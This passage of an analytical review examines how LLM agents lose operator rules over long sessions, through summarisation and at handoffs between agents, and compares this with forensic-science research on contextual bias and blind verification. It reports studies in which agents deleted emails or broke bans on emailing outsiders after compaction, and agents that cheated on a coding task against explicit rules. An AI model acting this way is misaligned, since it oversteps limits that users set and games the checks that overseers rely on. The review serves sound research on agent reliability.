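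A rival explanation is that models imitate their own earlier replies. Each reply that includes the incident number gives the model an example to copy, but a reply that avoids bullet points doesn't, and a single reply that uses them sets a bad example. Gamage acknowledges that the experiment can't separate this from competition for attention. The Mistral results give some support to imitation. Adding the cloud tools lowered compliance with the bullet-point ban from 73% to 50% at turn 5 but made no difference at turns 13 and 25, so something other than the extra text was reducing compliance.

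### Repeating the rule

Gamage recommends restating prohibitions before compliance falls to 50%, estimated to happen after 10.6 turns for Mistral and 7.1 for Qwen. Gamage did not test this remedy, and the thresholds do not hold in every setup. With the cloud tools loaded, Qwen's compliance with the bullet-point ban was already 10% at turn 5, so a reminder every seven turns would come too late.

Other work supports reminders in general. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026), adding one sentence that told three models to follow the earlier formatting instructions raised compliance from 67–87% to 90–100%. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding agent that could stop following a standing instruction to run tests after editing code. The agent's builders insert a short reminder just before the decision that would otherwise go wrong.

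A reminder helps less if the model still remembers the rule. Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, gave seven models research briefs with fixed constraints, such as a budget, and repeatedly asked them to make their proposals more novel or more rigorous. When asked separately, the models restated the constraints with 97% accuracy. Yet human raters found a violation in 36.6% of the proposals written under this pressure, compared with 7.7% of those written after a single request. Reviewing the brief partway through helped some models but not others.

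### A replication that found the opposite

A pre-planned replication of Gamage's asymmetry ran 1,800 sessions with DeepSeek V4 Pro. At a depth of ten turns, compliance was 0% for requirements and 39% for prohibitions, whereas Mistral's compliance was 67 points higher for requirements. DeepSeek may have lost the requirement during the session or never adopted it, but neither explanation fits a general rule that requirements persist.

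In the same project, the filler conversation repeated words from the rules, so longer sessions contained more accidental reminders. The choice of filler can therefore change how quickly a rule appears to decay.

Coding agents can also become less likely to follow an instruction as they work. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) reports that the odds that an agent followed a standing instruction fell by 5.6% with each additional function it wrote. At a constant rate, the odds would be 44% lower after ten more functions (0.944^10 ≈ 0.56). But the decline was uneven, and agents still followed the instruction 55% of the time after first failing to do so.

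The evidence still supports a narrower claim, that some models stop following some rules in long, ordinary sessions without anyone trying to mislead them. Whether a rule conflicts with the model's habits may matter more than whether it is worded as a prohibition. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) found over 99% compliance with coding rules that matched what models do by default, and markedly less with rules that went against those defaults. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) reports a similar pattern. An agent that guided people through reflection exercises used its scripted ending in 98% of sessions, but offered substantive praise in about a third of its turns despite being told not to. Habit doesn't explain everything, though. Qwen always began with the status label but usually left out the audit tag, and a model would write neither unprompted.

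### Is "verify before deleting" a requirement or a prohibition?

Logically, the rule forbids only deleting without checking first, so an agent that never deletes anything obeys it without checking. But when an agent needs to delete something, the rule works like a requirement, because the agent must take the extra step of checking first.

If models keep following a requirement by imitating their earlier replies, the rule to check before deleting is vulnerable under either description. A model that has included the incident number in every reply has many examples to copy by turn 20. But if the first deletion doesn't come up until then, the log contains no example of a check before a deletion. An agent that has already verified several deletions should be more reliable, and one that skipped a check without consequences should be less so. These are predictions, because Gamage's rules all concerned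 formatting. A simulated session could test them by varying how many verified deletions the log contains before the consequential one.

### Long procedures

Operators often include a check as one step in a longer procedure, and models become less accurate as procedures get longer. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models written arithmetic procedures in which each step combines earlier results. Average accuracy fell from 63% on five-step procedures to 20% on 95-step ones. Some models answered before reaching the end or wrote out fewer steps than the procedure contained.

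If small errors occurred independently at each step, accuracy would have fallen much more steeply. A 95-step procedure is 19 times as long as a five-step one, so the expected accuracy would be 0.63^19, or about 0.02%. The average probably mixes models that fail at any length with models that handle long procedures well, so it is a poor guide to how often a particular agent will miss a particular step.

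Checks could be more vulnerable than these figures suggest, because training on results penalises a skipped check far less reliably than a skipped arithmetic step. They could also be less vulnerable, because many of the 15 models are small and none had tools to do the arithmetic.

An agent can also get the steps in the wrong order. In *StepBench* (2026), the newer model GPT-5.6-sol restored the exact order of shuffled steps in 86.8% of two-step procedures but only 33.1% of those with nine or more. Most of its answers were close to the reference order, and swapping two unrelated steps does no harm, but a check moved to after a deletion can no longer prevent it.

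### Summaries that leave the rule out

When a session grows too long for the model's prompt, the agent program typically has a model summarise it and continues from the summary. OpenClaw may have lost Summer Yue's instruction to wait for her approval this way. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recreated that case with a simulated inbox and gpt-oss-120b, a downloadable OpenAI model. Before the session was summarised, the agent deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. Afterwards, when the user merely encouraged it to continue, it deleted emails in 30.

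The summary kept the rule in 25 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in two of them (8%), compared with 28 of the other 75 (37%). Restating the rule in the first message after compression reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Restating it may have failed in those 13 because a summary can change the task as well as drop the rule. One summary described the job as deleting promotional and spam emails, so a restated rule would have had to override an apparent order to delete.

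In *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026), seven models never broke rules such as a ban on emailing outsiders while the rule was visible, but they did so in 30% of runs after compression. GLM-5.1 broke the rule 60% of the time when it worked from a summary that omitted it, and never did when the rule was added to the same summary. The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the one that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries, and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's.

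Compression raised violations of local policies, such as spending limits, by 50 percentage points. For actions that models often refuse anyway, violations rose by 6 points on average, and by 14 points (about three runs in 21) for deleting from a production database. An operator's instruction to look up a database's environment first is probably closer to a spending limit, because models have no general reluctance to skip that check. Chen found no increase in violations when the rule was in the system message, which contains the operator's standing instructions and which the agent program left uncompressed.

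Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined 269 instructions from 44 real coding sessions. The next summary dropped 19% of them overall, but the rate depended heavily on the type of instruction:

| Type of instruction | Share dropped |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What not to do or touch | 36.8% |

"Verify before deleting" belongs to both of the types of instruction that are vulnerable to being lost in compression. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without the rule. An agent can also use its files to recover much of what it was building, but the rule may exist only in the conversation.

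Wang and colleagues found that only 17% of rules survived on average, and that rules about how to work survived least often. Their conditions were harsher, since they usually placed the rule at the start of about 100,000 tokens of other material, and two of their compression methods kept almost nothing.

More instructions get lost when a program summarises its own summaries. Salle and colleagues gave agents a programming task with three rules against cheating. The first summary omitted an average of 0.92 rules, and the tenth omitted 1.93. If each summary had dropped 31% of the remaining rules, as the first did, about 97% would have been missing by the tenth, but only 64% were. Differences between models could explain the slower loss, since GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73 rules per summary and Claude Opus 4.6 only 0.51. The missing rules can't explain why agents started cheating, because the cheating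 began before the first summary.

Storing the user's rules separately works better than asking the summariser to preserve them. Salle's summarisers were explicitly asked to keep the user's constraints. Wang and colleagues instead had a small model read each user message, record any standing rule in a separate list and attach the list to every summary. The list kept over 90% of the rules, and compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. However, they measured compliance mainly with two-option questions about what to do next, and answering those is easier than remembering the rule in the middle of a task.

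### Handoffs between agents

When several agents share a case, the deciding agent may know the rule but not the fact that triggers it. Li and Wang (2026), in *Governance at the Boundary*, tested this with a simulated bank's customer checks. They gave every agent the bank's full policy and tried three arrangements. In the first, a single agent handled the whole case. In the second, three agents handled intake, research and the decision in turn, each passing only a summary to the next. In the third, a coordinating agent assigned work to others and saw only their reports.

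The table shows how often a decisive fact disappeared after an agent found it, when the fact had to pass through two handoffs to reach the deciding agent.

| Arrangement | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0 of 16 | 0 of 27 |
| Three stages | 9 of 16 (56%) | 1 of 30 (3%) |
| Coordinator | 22 of 26 (85%) | 1 of 18 (6%) |

The single agent lost nothing because it has no handoff. The gap between the models is more informative because it shows that a better summariser can avoid most of the loss. With Qwen, the coordinated agents found a decisive fact in 27 of 100 cases, compared with 16 for the single agent. But their reports left out the fact in 22 of those 27 cases, so the coordinator had decisive facts in fewer cases than the single agent did.

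The losses caused opposite mistakes. In one case, an agent learned that the customer's company had a hidden owner, but the report left the owner out, so nobody screened that person or escalated the case. In another, the customer shared a name with a politically exposed person, someone whose public position calls for extra scrutiny. Their birth dates and nationalities showed that they were different people, but the report omitted this, so the coordinator escalated a harmless case. In both cases, one agent lost the fact and a different agent made the wrong decision.

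It is much less certain whether splitting the work reduced compliance. Of all 596 runs, including those with a single agent, only 8 (1.3%) completed the task and followed the policy. Many runs hit the 25-step limit before finishing. The experiment can show that facts go missing at handoffs, but it had too few successes to measure how much that reduces compliance.

*Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) found that summaries can also omit that a claim is unverified, so later reviewers treat it as settled. This is a reason to pass along a claim's verification status as structured data.

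## What forensic science learned about context and premature conclusions

Human experts can also treat a colleague's unverified claim as settled. Forensic examiners compare traces from crime scenes, such as fingerprints, with reference material from suspects. They often know facts about the case that should not affect the comparison, such as whether the suspect has confessed. An unusually detailed record of a 2004 FBI fingerprint error shows how an early conclusion changed what an examiner saw. Psychologists have also tested experimentally how often irrelevant case information changes an examiner's conclusion.

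### The Mayfield error

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent an image of it to the FBI through Interpol. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the US Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, reconstructs the FBI's analysis of the print. A computer search of the FBI's criminal file returned 20 candidates, and an examiner, Terry Green, compared them with the print. On 19 March he declared a match with the fourth-ranked candidate, Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. A second examiner verified the match and the unit chief agreed.

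The FBI watched Mayfield around the clock and arrested him on 6 May. On 19 May, Spanish police told the FBI that the print belonged to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud. Mayfield left jail the next day, and the FBI later apologised.

Fingerprint examiners rely heavily on points where a ridge ends or splits in two. Green had charted 15 such points that the trace and Mayfield's print seemed to share. Investigators later checked these points against Daoud's print. Ten corresponded roughly to features on Daoud's finger as well, a coincidence that the Inspector General called extremely unusual and considered a major cause of the error. The other five did not exist on Daoud's finger. Green had interpreted unclear spots in the trace as features after seeing features at the same places in Mayfield's print.

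The Inspector General called this circular reasoning. The best evidence for it comes from the seven points Green marked on the trace for the computer search, before he had seen Mayfield's print. He later changed the type or position of five of them, each time to fit Mayfield's print better. Four of the five original readings turned out to be correct. Green told investigators that he routinely ignored his search markings when comparing prints. FBI rules did not require him to record his reading of the trace before the comparison, or to explain why he had changed it.

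The examiners also explained away differences. Under an FBI rule, a single difference without a valid explanation rules out a match. The upper left of the trace did not fit Mayfield's print at all, so they attributed it to a separate touch, although the ridges ran consistently across the gap. They counted tiny details such as pores when these agreed with Mayfield's print and disregarded them when they didn't. One pair of dots that the unit chief found "very persuasive" was missing from most of Mayfield's reference prints.

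The Inspector General concluded that the similarity of the prints had misled Green at the start, and that circular reasoning then led him to see further agreement that wasn't there. The office found no intentional misconduct. It thought Green would probably have avoided the circular reasoning if he had documented the clear features of the trace before the detailed comparison.

### Why the other examiners agreed

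The verifying examiner, John Massey, knew that Green had already declared a match. Several members of an outside panel that the FBI convened thought this knowledge had "tainted" the verification. The Inspector General found too little evidence to conclude that it had. Massey declined an interview and had left no notes on his reasoning. However, he had waited for Mayfield's original inked prints instead of relying on a digital copy, which suggests that he took the job seriously. The unit chief, who reviewed the result informally, admitted that his high regard for both men had biased him.

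Kenneth Moses, a fingerprint expert appointed by the court, also identified Mayfield, and the Inspector General gave weight to this. Moses had no FBI colleagues to please, so his mistake is evidence against workplace pressure as the explanation. But he knew the FBI's verdict, so expectation could still explain it. He later wrote that after he found eight shared features, "my mind shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". However, the prints were so similar that an examiner who knew nothing of the earlier verdicts might have made the same mistake, so we can't tell from this case whether expectation or the similarity of the prints was the cause.

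The unit's wider record gives more reason to doubt its verifications. In about three years and thousands of identifications, the chief never had to settle a disagreement between an examiner and a verifier, so either the first examiners were almost never wrong or the verifiers caught very little.

### Experiments on professional examiners

In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2005) gave five fingerprint examiners prints that the examiners themselves had matched in past casework. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up*, the researchers said that the prints were from the Mayfield error, which implied that they did not match. The examiners could use their normal laboratory facilities. One still reported a match, three reported no match and one could not decide, according to The Psychologist.

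Nobody in this study saw the prints again without the misleading story, so some of the changes could be ordinary inconsistency. Kassin, Dror and Kukucka (2013) cite research in which examiners who judged the same prints twice reached a different conclusion about 10% of the time. At that rate, the chance that at least four of five examiners would change their minds is

5 × 0.1^4 × 0.9 + 0.1^5 ≈ 0.0005

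or about 1 in 2,200. Inconsistency alone is therefore an unlikely explanation unless these prints were much harder than average. But with only five examiners, the result is compatible with a true rate of change anywhere from 28% to 99%. The story was also extreme, because it practically told the examiners the answer, and it pushed them away from a match, while the Mayfield error was a false match.

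Dror and Charlton later tested more ordinary context by leading examiners to believe that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) reports that the examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgments. That is only seven percentage points above the 10% baseline, which comes from a different study, so the effect of the context could be fairly small.

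DNA analysis leaves room for judgment when a sample contains DNA from several people. Stewart and Kukucka describe a study by Dror and Hampikian in which analysts interpreted the same mixture differently if they knew one of the suspects had accepted a plea bargain. The plea has no effect on whose DNA is in the sample, though it may be evidence of who committed the crime.

Fingerprint databases rank candidates by similarity. In another experiment, Dror, Wertheim and colleagues shuffled the ranking, changing nothing else, before giving it to examiners. Stewart and Kukucka report that the examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top and identified it as a match more often, whether or not it was the right one. Because the order was random, the prints themselves can't explain the preference.

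Context can also affect which evidence people collect, much as an early belief can narrow an agent's search. *Justice at Risk* cites research in which crime scene investigators secured traces differently depending on whether they had first heard the death described as a suicide or as violent.

*The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (Curley, Breese and colleagues, 2025) quotes a systematic review by Cooper and Meterko, which found that 29 studies in 14 forensic disciplines demonstrated an influence of confirmation bias. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and interpret evidence in line with what one already believes. The problem is clearly not limited to fingerprints. But the number of studies doesn't measure the size of the effect, and journals may be more willing to publish experiments that find an effect.

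### Random labels on innocent faces

Stewart and Kukucka asked 149 members of the public to act as examiners using facial recognition software. In each of two tasks, participants compared a picture of a perpetrator with three candidates, all presumably innocent, and picked one or none. In the first task, each candidate had a randomly assigned background: convicted of similar crimes, already in prison when the crime happened, or formerly in the military. In the second, the candidates had confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84, unrelated to their faces.

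Participants picked an innocent person 57% of the time in the background task and 74% of the time in the score task. Neither task had a version without labels, so we can't tell how many of these errors the labels caused.

In the background task, 84 people picked a face. If the labels had made no difference, about 28 would have chosen each type of candidate, but 43 chose the man with the criminal record, 22 the prisoner and 19 the veteran. About 15 more people than expected therefore chose the man with the criminal record, equal to 10% of all participants. The researchers assigned the labels at random, so differences between the faces are unlikely to explain this.

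The scores had no such effect on choices, which split 38, 35 and 37. Participants did rate the candidate with the top score as the most similar to the perpetrator, at 4.21 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.58 and 3.20 for the others. However, the face scored 98 was always first on the page and the face scored 84 was always last, so position could explain some or all of the difference in ratings.

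Curley and colleagues included a control condition without a hint, so readers can tell whether a hint helped or hurt accuracy. They showed 195 people short clips of someone walking down a corridor, each followed by a photograph, and asked whether both showed the same person. Before each photograph, participants read that a "super-recognizer", someone exceptionally good with faces, had called it a match, had called it a non-match, or had not seen it. The super-recognizer's verdicts were right half the time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

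| Super-recognizer's supposed verdict | Photograph of the same person | Photograph of someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Match | 83.5 | 75.5 |
| None | 82.3 | 78.7 |
| No match | 75.5 | 83.4 |

A wrong "no match" hint lowered accuracy by about 7 points. A wrong "match" hint, the kind of error that incriminates innocent people, lowered it by about 3 points, and that difference could be chance. Without the middle row, the table would show only an 8-point gap between right and wrong hints, and readers might assume that all of it was harm from the wrong hints.

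### How one biased judgment feeds the next

*Biased and Biasing* (Dror, 2025), by the psychologist behind many of these experiments, describes two ways bias spreads. In a bias cascade, the same biasing information reaches several people. For example, the police might tell both the DNA analyst and the fingerprint examiner that a witness has identified the suspect. In a bias snowball, each person's verdict also influences the next person's. The fingerprint examiner then hears about both the witness and the DNA result, which the witness's statement may already have influenced.

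A court that hears all three may count the witness more than once. Suppose the odds that the suspect is guilty start at 1 to 100, and the witness's identification should multiply them by 10. The DNA sample is really uninformative, but the analyst knows about the witness and reports a result that the court also treats as multiplying the odds by 10. The court arrives at

1/100 × 10 × 10 = 1

or even odds, a 50% chance of guilt. The evidence supports odds of only 1 to 10, or about 9%.

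Agreement between examiners is also less valuable when one knows another's conclusion in advance. If four examiners each had a 10% chance of missing an error, and their mistakes were independent, all four would miss one error in 10,000. If the last three always followed the first, all four would miss one in 10. Dror reports that in April 2024 an Oregon court barred prosecutors from presenting evidence that a second firearms examiner had verified the first one's conclusions, because the second examiner had known them in advance.

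The Mayfield case contains a loop of this kind. The examiners knew nothing about Mayfield's religion or work when they identified him. The match set off an investigation, which found that he was Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute. These facts then reached the laboratory. On 13 April, Spanish police reported that their own comparison was negative. Two days later, without having asked the Spanish police for their reasons, the laboratory told the FBI's counterterrorism division that it was "absolutely confident" in its identification.

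One examiner admitted they might have been more sceptical and caught the error if the match had been with somebody like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from washing machine advertisements. The Inspector General thought what the examiners had learned about Mayfield probably contributed to their failure to reconsider, but gave more weight to the similarity of the prints and the laboratory's overconfidence.

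### Why honesty, experience and awareness are not enough

Dror argues that cognitive bias is mostly automatic and unconscious, so an honest examiner can be biased without noticing. Green's changes to his markings fit this account, since he described his method openly to investigators, apparently without seeing it as a problem.

Experience may not protect forensic experts from bias. Stewart and Kukucka know of only one study that directly compared how easily experts and novices are biased, and it found that misleading information affected experienced crime scene investigators and students equally at a mock crime scene. One study is thin support for a general rule, and Dror's further claim that experience can make bias worse needs more evidence. Some evidence also suggests that professional face examiners make more cautious decisions than novices, which would protect some innocent people.

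Curley and colleagues conclude that skill with faces gave no protection, but their data are a weak test of this. Only one of their 195 participants scored as a super-recognizer, and scores on the skill test did not predict overall accuracy in the main task.

Warnings have a poor record of preventing bias. A standard fingerprint text had already cautioned examiners against seeing details in a murky trace because a clear reference print suggested them. Curley and colleagues also cite an experiment in which fictitious verdicts from face recognition software swayed participants even though the researchers had asked them to disregard the verdicts. An examiner who has seen the expected answer can't choose to judge as if they hadn't, so the remedies concentrate on controlling what examiners see and when.

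### The dispute over how large the effects are

The most realistic of these experiments are small, and the large ones use members of the public. The Office of Justice Programs, a US government agency, calls the study of five examiners the first conducted under real criminal justice working conditions. Stewart and Kukucka paid their participants $2.65 each, and only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two mistakes on a six-item attention check. They argue that inattention usually weakens experimental effects, and that real searches return more candidates who look more like the perpetrator. Both points are reasonable, but an inattentive participant may also rely on an easy label more than a professional would.

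Context also seems to affect judgments mainly when the evidence is ambiguous. Stewart and Kukucka cite studies in which context influenced judgments of difficult fingerprints, distorted bite marks and inconclusive lie detector charts more than judgments of clear ones. The average effect across all casework could therefore be small. Curley and colleagues found no greater effect with blurred video, but the blur lowered accuracy only from 82% to 78%, so the video may not have been ambiguous enough to test this.

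Errors occur in ambiguous cases, and database searches produce more such cases. A search of millions of prints finds the most similar ones, including those that belong to the wrong person. A member of the FBI's outside panel told the Inspector General that he had encountered 25 to 30 false identifications in 14 years on a certification board, and that all but one involved candidates from computer searches. Fingerprint examiners are also often exposed to biasing information. According to Dror, they learn about the suspect's criminal history more than 40% of the time.

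Another objection is that context is sometimes relevant. A pathologist may need a dead person's medical history, and a participant who defers to a super-recognizer acts sensibly if super-recognizers are usually right. Experts can also disagree about what is biasing. Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, asked 52 legal psychologists how they would assess a child's allegation of abuse. Some wanted to watch the video of the interview first because it was the original evidence. Others wanted to read the transcript first because the child's visible emotions might sway them.

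Stewart and Kukucka answer that an examiner who reaches the right conclusion because of a confession has added no evidence from the fingerprint, yet the court believes it has two separate pieces of evidence. This argument is strong when someone else will combine the evidence later, but weaker for a detective who must decide alone whether to make an arrest and should use everything available. An agent deciding whether to delete a database is usually in the detective's position. It can't ignore the context altogether, but it can examine the database before reading any context that suggests what it will find.

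## How forensic laboratories order and blind the evidence, and how well it works

Forensic laboratories have two main ways to keep context from distorting an examiner's judgment. They withhold information the examiner doesn't need, such as a suspect's confession, and they delay information that the examiner needs but that could sway the analysis, such as the suspect's fingerprints. Experiments show that both kinds of information can bias examiners. There is much less evidence on whether withholding or delaying the information makes the final conclusions more accurate.

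### Trace first, suspect second

Linear sequential unmasking (LSU) controls when an examiner sees the suspect's reference material. *Context Management Toolbox*, a 2015 letter by Dror, Thompson, Meissner and colleagues, sets out the steps. The examiner first studies the trace alone, documents its features and records a level of confidence in each, for example green for certain, yellow for less certain and red for questionable. The examiner sees the reference material only after completing this record, and then compares it with the trace.

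An older procedure, sequential unmasking, used the same order but let examiners revise their reading of the trace without limit, as long as they documented the changes. Dror and colleagues object that a documented change can still be biased, but they would still allow some changes because the reference material sometimes reveals a real oversight. A laboratory could cap the number of changes, or let examiners add features but not remove them. It could also let examiners revise doubtful features fairly freely, but forbid changes to features they had marked as certain or require a colleague to review those changes blind. If a trace has many doubtful features, several examiners could read it independently and agree on a description before anyone sees the reference.

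The Mayfield case illustrates why the choice of limit matters. A ban on changes would have preserved four correct readings and one mistake among the five that Terry Green revised. A rule that allowed additions would have helped less, because Green also read new features into unclear spots.

According to Dror, the FBI has since put more emphasis on working from the trace to the suspect, partly in response to the Inspector General's findings. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* describes a fingerprint system that builds LSU into the software. Two experts each do the whole examination without knowing the other's opinion. They mark the trace in three colours before seeing the reference print, and use a fourth colour, blue, for any feature they add afterwards. This lets a reviewer see how much of the claimed agreement appeared only after the comparison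 began.

### Ranking all the case information

LSU suits work in which an examiner compares two patterns. In 2021, Dror and Kukucka expanded it into LSU-E, which also covers fields such as pathology and digital forensics. LSU-E aims to make examiners more consistent as well as less biased. It orders case information by three criteria. Biasing power is how strongly an item could push an examiner towards a particular conclusion. Objectivity is how little its meaning depends on the reader's beliefs. Relevance is how essential it is to the task. Examiners start with information that is objective, relevant and unlikely to bias them.

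*A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a worksheet. The user names an item and its source, rates the item from 1 to 5 on each criterion, explains the ratings and writes down how to limit any harmful influence. Low ratings are better, so the user is in effect rating subjectivity and irrelevance. Ideally, someone other than the examiner completes the worksheet before the examiner receives anything.

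The table applies their suggested ratings to the main items in the Mayfield case.

| Item | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint from the detonator bag | 1 | 3, or up to 5 if unclear | 1 | Analyse and document it first |
| Ranking of candidates from the database search | 4 | 4 | 3 | Have a colleague run the search and shuffle the candidates; reveal the ranking after the first decision |
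| Mayfield's reference prints | 4 | 4 | 1 | Show them once the trace is documented |
| First examiner's verdict | 4 | 3 | 5 | Hide it from the verifier |
| Mayfield's background | 4 | 4 | 5 | Withhold it |

The reference prints and Mayfield's background have the same biasing power, but the examiner needs the prints to make a comparison, so the worksheet delays the prints and withholds the background. Quigley-McBride and colleagues suggest that laboratories might set cut-off scores above which examiners never see an item, but they don't specify the values. A cut-off based on biasing power alone would not work, because any value that excluded Mayfield's background would also exclude his reference prints.

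Some measures in the table would have helped more than others. Documenting the trace first directly addresses the circular reasoning. Shuffling the candidates would probably have changed little, since Green chose the one ranked fourth. Quigley-McBride and colleagues write that the examiners knew Mayfield was on an FBI watch list. But his background reached the laboratory only after the identification, so withholding it could not have prevented the original mistake.

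### Case managers and blind verifiers

Somebody has to see all the information to decide what to hide from the examiner. *Developing Effective Methods for Addressing Contextual Bias in Forensic Science* (Thompson, 2018) describes the case manager model as one of three general approaches. In this model, a laboratory gives the job to a separate employee who knows the full context, and the examiner sees only what the analysis requires. The case manager's own expectations could still affect which items go forward for testing.

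Blind verification hides the first examiner's result from the second. Mattijssen, Witteman and colleagues (2020), in *Cognitive biases in the peer review of bullet and cartridge case comparison casework*, compared blind and ordinary reviews of real firearms cases. The odds that the two examiners disagreed about the strength of the evidence were about five times as high in blind reviews. If non-blind reviewers disagreed in 5% of cases, blind ones would disagree in about 21%. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, call this the only empirical study of verification in firearms work. They add that the effect was stronger when the first examiner had higher professional status, which suggests that reviewers were deferring to the first examiner.

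The study is good evidence that informed reviewers agree too readily. It can't show that blind review reduces errors, because nobody knew the right answers in those cases. Some of the extra disagreements may have exposed the first examiner's mistakes, and others may have been the reviewer's mistakes. The benefit also depends on how the laboratory settles disagreements.

In eight of the first 40 blind firearms verifications at the Houston Forensic Science Center, the second examiner reached a different conclusion from the first. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the two examiners then discussed each case until they agreed, so none went to a third examiner. A junior examiner who would have deferred during an ordinary verification might still defer in that discussion, but recording both original conclusions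 at least preserves evidence of the disagreement.

Scurich and Albright also discuss a 2023 proficiency test in which examiners compared bullets with samples from a known gun. For the three difficult bullets, all fired from a different gun, 19.2% of answers were false identifications. One examiner who made this error said that a colleague who knew the conclusion had verified it. A blind verifier might have caught the mistake, but one who erred independently at the same rate would have repeated it nearly one time in five. The chance would be higher if some sets of bullets were especially misleading.

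### Line-ups with known non-matches

In an evidence line-up, also called the filler-control method, the examiner compares the trace with the suspect's sample and several fillers, which are samples the laboratory knows are not the source, without knowing which sample is the suspect's. If there are five fillers, an examiner who is convinced that something must match and picks at random will choose an innocent suspect's sample one time in six. The other five times, the examiner will choose a filler, and the laboratory will know at once that the examiner has made an error.

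Filler choices also let a laboratory estimate errors it can't see. If examiners choose fillers in 50 cases where the suspect is innocent, they have probably chosen the suspect in about 10 more. But this works only if an innocent suspect's sample resembles the trace no more than each filler does. That assumption fails for suspects found through a database search unless the fillers are just as similar to the trace.

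*Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?*, an experiment with mock fingerprint examiners, found that line-ups can substantially reduce matches to innocent suspects, but concluded that neither line-ups nor the standard method is better overall. It recommends changes that would make line-ups more useful for clearing suspects, such as asking examiners to rank all the samples by similarity. Quigley-McBride and colleagues attribute the lower bias in line-ups to examiners becoming more conservative. Examiners who declare fewer matches make fewer false identifications but can also miss more true ones, so a trial that counts only false identifications will overstate the method's benefit.

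### A test of evidence order

Otgaar and colleagues illustrate LSU-E with a pathologist who examines the body before reading about the circumstances. In *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making*, Dror, Wolf and colleagues (2022) tested that order with 252 participants recruited through a professional organisation of medical examiners. The participants judged four deaths from single gunshot wounds. Everyone saw the same autopsy photographs, but the case history and scene photographs suggested suicide for some participants and homicide for others. Some saw the autopsy material first and others saw the context first, and all gave a verdict after each stage.

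The context largely decided the verdict. Counting only final verdicts of suicide or homicide, 153 of 178 were suicide when the context suggested suicide, and 181 of 191 were homicide when it suggested homicide. The overall distribution of verdicts shifted by 45.4% after the second stage when the context came second, compared with 16.3% when it came first. Because these percentages compare the totals for each verdict, changes in opposite directions cancel out, so the share of people who changed their minds was probably higher.

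Dror and colleagues suggest that in cases like these, where the autopsy contributes little, the order has little or no effect. Adding up their counts of final verdicts gives a different picture:

| Order | Final verdicts | Agreed with the context | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopsy first | 262 | 193 (74%) | 34 (13%) |
| Context first | 272 | 141 (52%) | 88 (32%) |

People who saw the autopsy first, the order that LSU-E recommends, followed the context more often. Perhaps what they saw last carried the most weight, as in the guilt ratings that Bessis and colleagues collected. Each person judged several cases, so the verdicts aren't independent, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large. Many participants left cases unanswered, which could explain part of the gap.

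This does not make the recommended order wrong. Pathologists often need the circumstances to tell suicide from homicide, so following them isn't necessarily a mistake. The researchers had also edited the stories, so there was no correct verdict to compare the participants' verdicts with. Putting the autopsy first also produced a record of what each person concluded from the autopsy alone, which would let a court see how much the context had contributed. But the result is a reason not to assume that looking at the evidence early protects the final conclusion. Participants could change their verdicts freely, whereas LSU restricts changes to the first analysis, and those restrictions may matter more than the order.

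### Test cases hidden in ordinary work

Accredited laboratories regularly test their examiners, but the examiners usually know they are being tested. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 study in which laboratories made more false positives and more false negatives on disguised samples than on declared ones. Declared tests can also be easy. Scurich and Albright quote the president of a major test supplier acknowledging commercial pressure to make them easier.

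Houston therefore began slipping fake cases into its normal work in 2015. Quality staff invent a suspect, prepare evidence with a known answer and submit it through the police property room under a real officer's name. Examiners still detect some of the fake cases from clues such as handwriting too neat for a police officer, a crowbar with fingerprints where nobody would hold it, or a gun from the laboratory's own collection. An examiner who correctly reports a fake case wins a coffee shop gift card, and one who guesses wrong pays a dollar.

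By the end of 2018 the laboratory had submitted 973 cases, including the blind verifications, and completed 901, all satisfactorily. Examiners recognised 51 as tests, or about 6% of those meant to be secret. These results are reassuring, but about three-quarters of the completed cases were in toxicology or drug analysis, which rely less on an examiner's visual judgment than fingerprint or firearms comparison does. Only 25 of the secret cases involved firearms, and no errors in 25 tests is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 11%. For the 107 fingerprint comparisons, the upper limit is about 3%.

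"Satisfactory" was also a narrow standard, because drug cases passed if the analyst reported the right substance. In one case, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box asking for fingerprint processing, and the drug testing made that processing impossible. As with a false pass by an agent, the correct final result hid a missed step, although here the laboratory noticed and added a third check.

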